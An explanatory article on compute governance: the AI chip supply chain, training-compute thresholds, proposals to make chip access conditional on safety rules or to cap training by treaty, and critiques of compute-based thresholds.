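# Chip access as the means of enforcing AI safety rules

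## How training an AI model depends on chips, factories and data centers

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that AI models need. Companies train the most capable models on AI chips, which are processors built for the calculations involved, and house them by the tens of thousands in large data centers. A few firms design the chips, one firm manufactures most of them, and a handful of companies own most of the data centers. Supporters of compute governance want governments to use that concentration to find every developer who trains at the largest scale, and to let those developers buy or rent chips only if they follow safety practices, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

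Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that four properties of compute make it useful for governing AI. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips, because it fills a building and draws megawatts of power. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can count chips and add up their speeds. Very few firms make up the supply chain. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and cannot easily recall. Whether the properties of compute are enough to enforce safety rules is in dispute, and much of the dispute is about how many chips a large training run needs, who makes them and where they are.

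### Training, inference and linked chips

An AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, a program repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, and shifts the numbers slightly to shrink the error. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The totals for large models are so big that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

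Developers spend this much because a model's basic performance improves along a fairly smooth curve as its size, data and compute grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the performance that a dollar of chips buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on chips.

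Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Sastry and colleagues roughly estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. Separate copies do not need to communicate, so a company can spread them around the world. Training is harder to divide because thousands of chips each process part of the data, then must combine their corrections to the model before the next step can start. One slow link delays the whole cluster. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) describes training as thousands of chips working in parallel and continuously exchanging data at very high speed. Developers have therefore mostly trained models at single large sites with expensive networking.

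A developer's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates who owns and uses AI chips, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Epoch had earlier found that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

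### From design to data center

The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. The OECD cites estimates that give Nvidia over 80% of the market for AI graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally developed for video games. That figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers. To compare chips from different designers, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that all designers together had sold roughly 20 million, which puts Nvidia's share at about 65%. Epoch AI also found that Google, which uses chips of its own design, was the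 largest single owner of AI compute at that date. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would therefore miss about a third of the world's stock of AI computing power.

Nvidia and Google own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, and for AI chips the foundry is almost always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. The OECD repeats this figure, but it is the company's own. Independent estimates cover contract manufacturing of all kinds of chips, not just AI chips. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) gives TSMC 75% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung 6% and China's SMIC 5%. TrendForce, another market research firm, put TSMC's share at 72.5% a quarter earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's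 market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

Despite TSMC's lead, Intel and Samsung can also make chips of the newest generation, the 2-nanometer class. Both brought such chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those chips were not AI accelerators, and Counterpoint Research still names Samsung's yield, the proportion of working chips on each silicon wafer, as the obstacle to winning advanced orders.

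Foundries print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, and the newest chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Its two large competitors, Nikon and Canon, have not brought the technology to market. Sastry and colleagues note that ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently, and that possibility matters for China's own chip production.

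A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so each AI chip carries stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so the ranking can change quickly, though the number of suppliers has not changed.

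Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Specialist companies do this for ordinary chips, but TSMC does much of the packaging for AI chips itself, using a process called CoWoS, so it controls two consecutive stages of production. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, put TSMC's target for CoWoS at 125,000 wafers a month. According to Counterpoint Research, demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026.

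Server makers then mount the chips, typically eight H100s to a machine, and data center operators wire the machines together. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from compute providers, the companies that own AI chips in data centers and sell time on them.

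Analysts call a stage with so few firms a chokepoint, because whoever controls it controls everything that passes through it. No government has all of these firms in its own territory, since chip design is mostly in the United States, fabrication in Taiwan, lithography in the Netherlands, and memory largely in South Korea.

### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to spend 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on H100s. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and about half that for the 16-bit numbers that much training has used. Chips in a cluster also lose time waiting for one another, so we assume a useful rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per chip, about 40% of the 16-bit peak.

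A developer training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100 chips, assuming each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and so performs 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. A single H100 would need almost 8,000 years. If each chip sustained 6 × 10^14 FLOP a second, the developer would need about 21,000 chips. At the original speed but over 180 days, it would need about 16,000.

Epoch AI puts server power at 1,275 watts per H100, or about 1,450 watts including networking and other computing equipment. For 32,000 chips, that comes to 47 megawatts. Cooling and other building loads multiply this by 1.1 to 1.7, bringing the total to roughly 50 to 80 megawatts, about as much as some tens of thousands of American homes use. Sastry and colleagues' figure of more than 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s is consistent with this estimate, but it isn't an independent check because both start from the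 same Nvidia server.

Newer chips let the same training run fit in a smaller data center. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents and puts its power draw at about 2,090 watts, so the run would take around 12,700 of them and 27 megawatts before cooling. A rule with a fixed FLOP threshold therefore covers smaller and less conspicuous data centers with each generation of chips.

In February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The largest sites can now go well beyond that. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, had over 600 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment in late 2025 and held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, nearly fifteen times the chips in the example. If the whole campus worked on one model at the same useful rate, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days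 and 1.5 × 10^27 in 90 days.

OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than fifty times the number in the example. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, used about 615,000. The example would occupy 0.2% of the roughly 16 million running worldwide. A run of 10^26 FLOP is far beyond a university or a start-up without large backers, but it is a minor project for the five biggest developers. Its electricity use alone would not make it stand out, because it would draw less than 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of around 140 data centers above that level in 2023.

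### Trigger, detector and lever

Regulators can put these quantities to three uses, which depend on the supply chain to very different degrees.

Lawmakers can use compute as a trigger for legal duties. They choose a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the duties apply, and developers count and report the operations (FLOP) they use. This requires no control over chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, worked this way. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests.

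Regulators can also use compute to detect who is training models, including developers who have reported nothing. The evidence can be chip sales, a data center's power supply or a compute provider's customer records. The 2023 order included a rule of this kind, which required companies to report any cluster in a single data center capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The 32,000 H100s in the example reach only 6.4 × 10^19 at their rated 8-bit speed, so a developer could have trained a model that crossed the reporting trigger on a cluster too small to be reported. An honest company would have reported the model anyway, but the cluster rule would not have exposed a dishonest one that used such a cluster.

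A chip maker can refuse to ship to a customer, and a compute provider can close a customer's account. Governments already restrict access to compute for purposes other than AI safety. In October 2022, for example, the United States barred sales of advanced AI chips to China. Conditional access would apply such restrictions to safety by letting a developer buy or rent large amounts of compute only if it follows set practices.

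Who could cut off an AI developer's chips depends on the developer. For OpenAI or Anthropic, it is mainly the companies that own the data centers they use. Google owns its data centers and designs its own chips, so the nearest outside company that could refuse it anything is a supplier such as TSMC, and a refusal there would stop new chips but leave the existing ones running. Cutting off a developer's chips also doesn't take away the models it has already trained. A finished model is a file, and a developer that loses a cluster of 32,000 chips can still run the model on a few dozen.

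### Safety cost

Regulators would need a way to enforce safety practices only because developers give up money, time or capability by following them. How much they give up varies enormously with the practice. Keeping a record of test results takes almost no money or time. A developer whose training run would take 90 days on 32,000 chips needs 100 days if it reserves a tenth of them for safety tests throughout. If it must instead wait three months for outside evaluators, the time to release doubles. Removing a dangerous ability may also remove useful ones.

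If a safety rule burdens every developer equally, none falls behind the others because of it. But a rival may avoid the burden because it works in another country, hides its training or ignores the rule. With equal access to chips, that rival releases its model first and takes customers and investors from the companies that complied. Those companies then have a reason to cut corners or lobby for repeal. Their government has a reason to listen, since the rule now burdens domestic firms while the untested model still reaches the public. Even a developer that wants the safety practices may therefore refuse to adopt them alone.

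Competitive pressure on companies that follow safety rules has limits. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may pay more for a model that has passed tests, which would offset part of the cost of following the rules. A rival that ignores the rules is also limited by how many chips it has. A rival with 16,000 H100s needs 180 days for the training run that takes its law-abiding competitor 90, so the competitor could spend three months on safety work and still finish at the same time.

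## The case for making chip access depend on safety rules

A shortage of chips can cancel the head start that a rival gains by ignoring safety rules. Supporters of conditional access want governments to create that shortage.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and it ends up with a trained model. A government could try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues rated each of them on the four properties they see in compute:

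| | Outsiders can detect it | Its holder can exclude others | Anyone can quantify it | Few firms supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings are the judgment of nineteen authors, five of whom listed OpenAI as an affiliation, but the reasoning behind most of the ratings is solid.

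The clearest difference between chips and files or algorithms is that it is easier to stop people from using chips. To use a chip, a developer must own it or rent it from the owner. The owner controls the network connection through which instructions reach the chip, and can unplug it. A hacker who breaks into a cluster loses access once the operator notices, but keeps any files already copied. A chip also has a fixed speed, so the time one developer uses on it is unavailable to others. A developer can keep an algorithm secret for a while, but after publication anyone can repost it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

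Skilled people are harder to measure than either. Citation counts differ between fields and favor older scientists, and a government that respects civil liberties has little say over whom a researcher works for or what she thinks about.

The rating for detecting compute looks the most generous. Sastry and colleagues concede that most large data centers hold ordinary hardware and that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial building. They also concede that finding a data center does not reveal which models run there. To learn that, a regulator needs the operator's help.

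### Why regulators would act before a model exists

Most product regulation covers sale and use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to play a part in regulating AI, but give two reasons why such rules would fail against the worst harms. First, a copy of a model runs on few chips, so regulators could not find every copy, especially one that criminals or a hostile state had stolen. Second, even small-scale use may do great harm. One user could get a design for a new pathogen from a model and pass it on, and a company that runs a model only for its own staff may give it access to private code.

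Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The files of the top openly released models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Training is the last point at which a developer still needs a large supply of chips, which others can withhold. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly covers some of the chemicals used to make weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

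### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues argue that control of compute gives governments three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and at what scale, which governments could learn by requiring reports from compute providers or keeping an international register of AI chips. Allocation means deciding who gets compute. A government could, for example, subsidize chips for medical research, or buy up chips and hold them back to slow the whole field. Enforcement means responding to rule-breaking with fines, by withholding chips, or through on-chip mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip that limit how its owner can use it. Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms highly speculative.

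Conditional access uses all three powers and addresses a weakness in allocation. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool, because officials must know in advance which projects will do good or harm. Under conditional access, officials have less to predict, since developers qualify by what they do. The paper's nineteen authors say they did not agree on which of these powers governments should have.

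### What a developer would have to do

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, developed the idea into a set of duties that grow stricter over time. He also co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so his scheme is not independent support for their case.

The duties Belfield proposes start at a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the scale of the 90-day run on 32,000 H100s. Officials would rather regulate by what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training, whereas they can know its compute in advance. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only frontier developers, the companies that train at or near the largest scale of their day. He expects five to ten companies to qualify, each with one or two such runs a year.

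Before the run starts, the developer notifies the government. In a later phase it also submits a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant must. Eventually the regulator could refuse permission.

The developer also explains how it protects the model from theft. Belfield uses the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organization. In 2024 he wrote that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal employee. Protection against a hostile state would take the fourth or fifth level, and he thinks companies would need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach them.

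Companies that own large data centers report them, along with any large jobs they run for foreign customers. Auditors could later check for undeclared training. One proposal is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, and the test doesn't reveal what it was computing.

After training, the developer shares the results of its safety tests. In the stricter phase, independent testers also examine the model, some of them during training, and the regulator can delay the release until the developer runs more tests or retrains it.

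Belfield would enforce these duties by letting a company accumulate large numbers of the newest AI chips only if it accepts all of this oversight. He took the four duties from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked, so his proposal can no longer build on that order in the United States.

Belfield also argues that the burden would be small next to the cost of a training run. That is easy to believe of a notice or a security report, which a company can prepare while it plans the run, but much less convincing for approval before release, which could double the time to market. Developers would therefore be most tempted to cheat in the strict phases, so the threat of losing chips is most needed there.

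### Compute providers as gatekeepers

If chip access depends on safety rules, someone has to check a developer's documents before the chips start running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving that job to compute providers, much as governments already require banks to look for money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. Each provider typically serves several AI companies and can tell which customers matter from the size of their orders. A provider can also enforce the rules more selectively than a chip exporter, which loses control of a chip once it ships. The provider can slow a customer down, stop one job or close the account, and can restore access when the customer complies.

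Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers and rate some as much more practical than others. As securers, providers help protect models from theft, and they can already stop opportunistic attackers but not expert teams with state backing. As record keepers, they would mostly store data that they already collect for billing. As verifiers, they would start with a know-your-customer check to identify the customer and its owners, then check whether the customer uses the chips as it claims. As enforcers, they can already cut off an account.

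A provider can verify a lot about a customer's work without reading its code. From the invoice, it can calculate the most computation the customer could have used. If a customer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the rental time and the peak 16-bit speed, and gets about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The customer may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, but not more than this limit. To narrow the range, the provider can read the counters on the chips that record operations, measure the power they draw, and watch the traffic between machines to see which are working on the same job. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably tell large-scale training from inference using these signals. The provider cannot see which data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a given safety test, without looking at confidential code. Secure areas inside newer chips might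 one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

So a provider can enforce conditions about identity, scale and paperwork, but a regulator or an outside tester has to judge whether the safety work behind the paperwork is any good. The simplest and most practical condition Heim and colleagues suggest is that the provider ask for proof that the developer has notified the government before it releases the chips. The 2023 executive order did not go that far. Even while it was in force, it gave nobody explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model.

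Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that run their own data centers, such as Google and Meta, so that no company could avoid them by calling its use internal. But these companies would then be controlling their own access to chips, so a government that wanted an independent check would need its own auditors or inspectors.

### What a developer would lose by skipping the rules

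Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP and skip the three months of outside evaluation. It asks a provider for 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider checks the developer's identity, asks for proof of notice, and turns it away. If the developer came back and said it only wanted to run an existing model for its customers, the traffic between the machines would not match that use, and the provider would suspend the account and report it.

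It could also split the order among four providers, with 8,000 chips at each. Each provider would then see a customer capable of at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to keep records in a common format and compare them. Buying the chips would be no easier under Belfield's scheme, which would have sellers log every transfer in a register. He thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start the register: Nvidia, TSMC, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

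Losing chip access can deter a developer more than a fine, as an example with invented round numbers shows. Suppose a finished model would bring in $1 billion in profit, and following the safety rules would cost the developer $100 million of that through delay and lost sales. If the regulator catches half of all violators, a $50 million fine costs a violator $25 million on average, so the developer does better by skipping the rules. The fine would have to reach $200 million before compliance paid off. If the penalty is instead the loss of the training run, skipping the rules costs $500 million on average at the same odds, five times the cost of compliance. The developer would do no better by cheating even if the regulator caught only one violator in ten, or one in twenty if the developer also stood to lose a second model of equal value.

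Making chip access conditional on safety rules has three advantages over fines, even though a large enough fine could deter just as well. The loss from being denied chips grows with the value of the model, so legislators don't have to guess the right penalty. The loss also comes before the model exists, whereas a fine would come after release and leave the model in use. And a provider can refuse access to a foreign company that no domestic court could force to pay a fine.

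Restricting chips can also cancel the head start a company gains by skipping safety rules, even if the company keeps some chips. Suppose a developer that follows the rules plans a 90-day run on 32,000 H100s. If safety work adds ten days, a rival that skips the work and has 28,800 chips finishes on the same day. If safety work adds 90 days, the rival must have no more than 16,000 chips to avoid finishing first. A loose restriction on chips is therefore enough when safety work adds little time, but a fairly tight one is needed when it adds a lot. In both cases, the rival no longer gets to market first, so other developers lose their reason to copy it or to lobby for repeal.

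A developer that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it already owns. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile, because each generation goes out of date within years or even months and a company must keep buying to stay competitive. The growth in training compute supports him. Suppose the 10^26 run were among the largest of its day and the largest runs kept doubling every six months, the average pace that Sastry and colleagues found from 2010. After two years the largest runs would be sixteen times as big, and a developer with only its old 32,000 H100s would need almost four years to complete one. But it could still repeat the old run every 90 days, which would remain a risk if a model of that size is already dangerous.

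### Newest chips only for participating countries

A developer that dislikes the rules may also move to a country without any. To address this, Belfield proposes a system modeled on the treaties on nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would set common safety standards, inspect compliance and help members benefit from AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would work like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members do not export nuclear material to countries that fail to meet the IAEA's safeguards. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of the newest AI chips to a country unless the agency had certified that country's oversight of developers. A country that later complied could start buying again.

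The idea depends on how few countries make the chips and the equipment used to manufacture them. Belfield counts five whose active participation it needs: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. He gives governments three reasons to join. They would not want dangerous models trained in places they cannot see, they would not want a "compute haven" to undercut their own companies the way a tax haven does, and once the agreement was running they would want to keep their own supply of chips. The rules would barely affect ordinary buyers, because data-center AI chips make up less than 1% of the most advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

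Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies without China. For Chinese developers, then, conditional access would at first amount to the existing American export controls plus a way out of them. How much it slowed those developers would depend on how well the controls worked. He also says the scheme would be much less attractive if more compute stopped making models better, if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute a model needs, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

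### A cap on training in place of conditions

Some people who want to govern AI through chips oppose giving developers access in return for following safety rules, because they think no existing safety practice is good enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on that basis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. By superintelligence they mean AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system share human values, so a regulator could not certify one as safe. They would therefore stop all progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

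The draft sets three limits on training. The last two columns of the table show how long each amount would take at the useful rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second per H100.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | On 16 H100s | On 32,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on training a new model | 5 years | 22 hours |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 6 months | 2 hours |
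| Above 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 13 minutes |

The ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold, and would have outlawed models that are already in wide use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They do not claim to know where the danger begins, but they chose a low limit because one set too high could be disastrous, and because better algorithms will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year.

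The columns also show why the draft sets its other important limit at 16 H100s. Any set of chips with more computing power than that would have to move into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a banned run on them would take years. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 10^22 run would take about a week, assuming the chips work at full speed. To stop people from linking small sets together, the draft counts chips as one set if they are in the same building or joined by a fast enough connection, and it also limits total memory. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the 16-H100 limit.

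Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them and hand over a register of every chip. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Nobody could transfer an AI chip without 14 days' notice and the approval of the treaty's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until officials had supervised its destruction.

To train a model between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions, such as for medical technology and self-driving cars, and would let companies keep running their existing models.

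Scher and colleagues add limits on research because a cap on compute alone would become less effective over time. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Governments would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or training easier to hide, and would check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. They also say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

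Neither China nor the United States would take the other's word that it was complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how each could check. Inspectors would visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to detect any chip being removed. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs at a facility that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that the time left unexplained was too short for a banned run. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 1% of a 90-day period, so its operator would have to account for more than 99% of the cluster's time. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could start at once, but that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development.

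Countries that stayed out of the treaty would get no AI chips and no equipment to make them. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They believe the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but they admit the political will did not exist. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, urges governments to build the monitoring now, before chips spread and training gets cheaper, even if they never use it to stop anything.

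### What conditions and caps have in common

Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same tools to steer AI development as to halt it. Belfield's scheme and the draft treaty both use training compute to decide when rules apply, trace chips from the factory to the data center, check what the largest clusters are doing, and deny chips to those who don't join. A government could build these common parts first and debate later whether to steer or halt development. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines the two aims. An international agency would set a limit on computation that nobody may cross, developers above a lower threshold would follow safety standards, and countries that did not sign would lose access to high-end chips.

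The two proposals have very different aims, though. Belfield wants leading companies to keep building larger models under supervision, and he expects his threshold to rise as the models grow. Scher and colleagues do not want the largest models to exist, and they would have to lower their limits if algorithms kept improving. China can stay outside Belfield's agency at the start, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose cannot work without it.

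Belfield's scheme can also withstand more violations than Scher and colleagues' treaty. Under Belfield's scheme, a company that evades the rules gets one model to market ahead of its rivals, and providers can refuse to serve the company the next time. That is a serious failure if the model is dangerous, but most companies still gain by complying as long as most cheats get caught. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so their treaty must stop every attempt. If regulators located every cluster of 32,000 H100s but missed a few hundred clusters of 100, they would have most of what Belfield needs but would leave a serious gap in the treaty, which is meant to monitor any set of more than 16.

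## The case against resting safety rules on computing power

Belfield's scheme and the draft treaty both use training compute to decide who must answer to a regulator, and both withhold chips from anyone who refuses. Some critics say that a count of operations is a poor measure of danger. Others would write rules for companies without using the count. Still others worry less that control of chips would fail than about what else a government could do with it if it succeeded.

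### What a count of operations misses

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* puts her case to policymakers, so the argument comes from a firm with an interest in the outcome. But much of it holds up. No law explains why its threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but those effects appear far below either number. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting the size at which a model will gain a particular ability, which legislators would need to know to set the threshold correctly.

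Hooker adds that small models now often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She credits cleaner data and techniques that add little to the operation count, such as teaching a finished model to follow instructions. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they rank models by parameters, while training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A model a tenth the size that trains on ten times the data uses about as much compute.

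OpenAI's models are better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, yet it did better on useful tasks such as coding. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, which refines the result. New post-training methods then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's round-number example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training under the old methods would need $20 million and $2 million under the new ones.

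*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million. At that price, the two sums above pay for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods and about 3 × 10^25 with the new ones. A legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would catch the model trained the old way and miss an equally good one trained the new way.

Epoch AI expects the gap to be temporary. Developers have been increasing post-training so quickly that it will soon use as much compute as pre-training, and the largest runs should then grow again. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025 because the new methods needed many experiments. The compute used in the final training run fell while OpenAI's need for chips grew, so GPT-5 is much stronger evidence against using compute to trigger legal duties than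 against using chips to enforce them.

A developer can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could give a model below a threshold the abilities of models above it. But a GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute without much more research. Regulators would still struggle to count inference compute toward the threshold, because the total would then depend on how people use the model as well as on how its developer trained it.

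### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of the case against compute-based rules. More training compute tends to lower a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. But each of these relationships is imprecise, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They also accept that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more training compute.

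Defenders of thresholds argue that regulators should use them only to choose which models to examine, and should then use tests of each model to decide what its developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because it is known in advance, outsiders can check it, and a developer can't reduce it, with the methods it has, without getting a weaker model. The EU's Digital Services Act works in a similar way. It classes online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users as very large, though user numbers don't measure harm, and then requires those platforms to assess their risks.

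Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Belfield's scheme meets this standard as long as developers lose their chips only for refusing to give notice or run tests. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues does not, because it makes crossing 10^24 FLOP an offense in itself. They would answer that nobody can yet test models well enough for a second stage of testing to be worthwhile.

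The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, whose developers can proceed after completing some paperwork and tests. It does little to address dangerous models below the threshold, because the rules don't require testing them. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. President Biden's executive order tried to cover such models with a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker reports that one model soon exceeded this threshold sixfold without seeming riskier than its predecessors, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

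Lowering the general threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones. Even at the current thresholds, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Belfield expected five to ten companies with one or two runs a year each. Hooker would adjust the threshold automatically to cover a fixed share of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. An automatic threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a developer that starts training in January would not know what the threshold will be in December, and the threshold would rise with the industry even if models of the old size were still dangerous.

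Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute is harder to defend now. They gave this advice partly because post-training usually took about 1% as much compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of the total, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more broadly that pre-training was easy to regulate because it needed conspicuous amounts of chips and energy and gave roughly predictable results. Regulators lose some of both advantages if progress comes from elsewhere.

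### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that laws cover particular companies rather than particular models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave the amount open and suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on compute. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after writing the paper.

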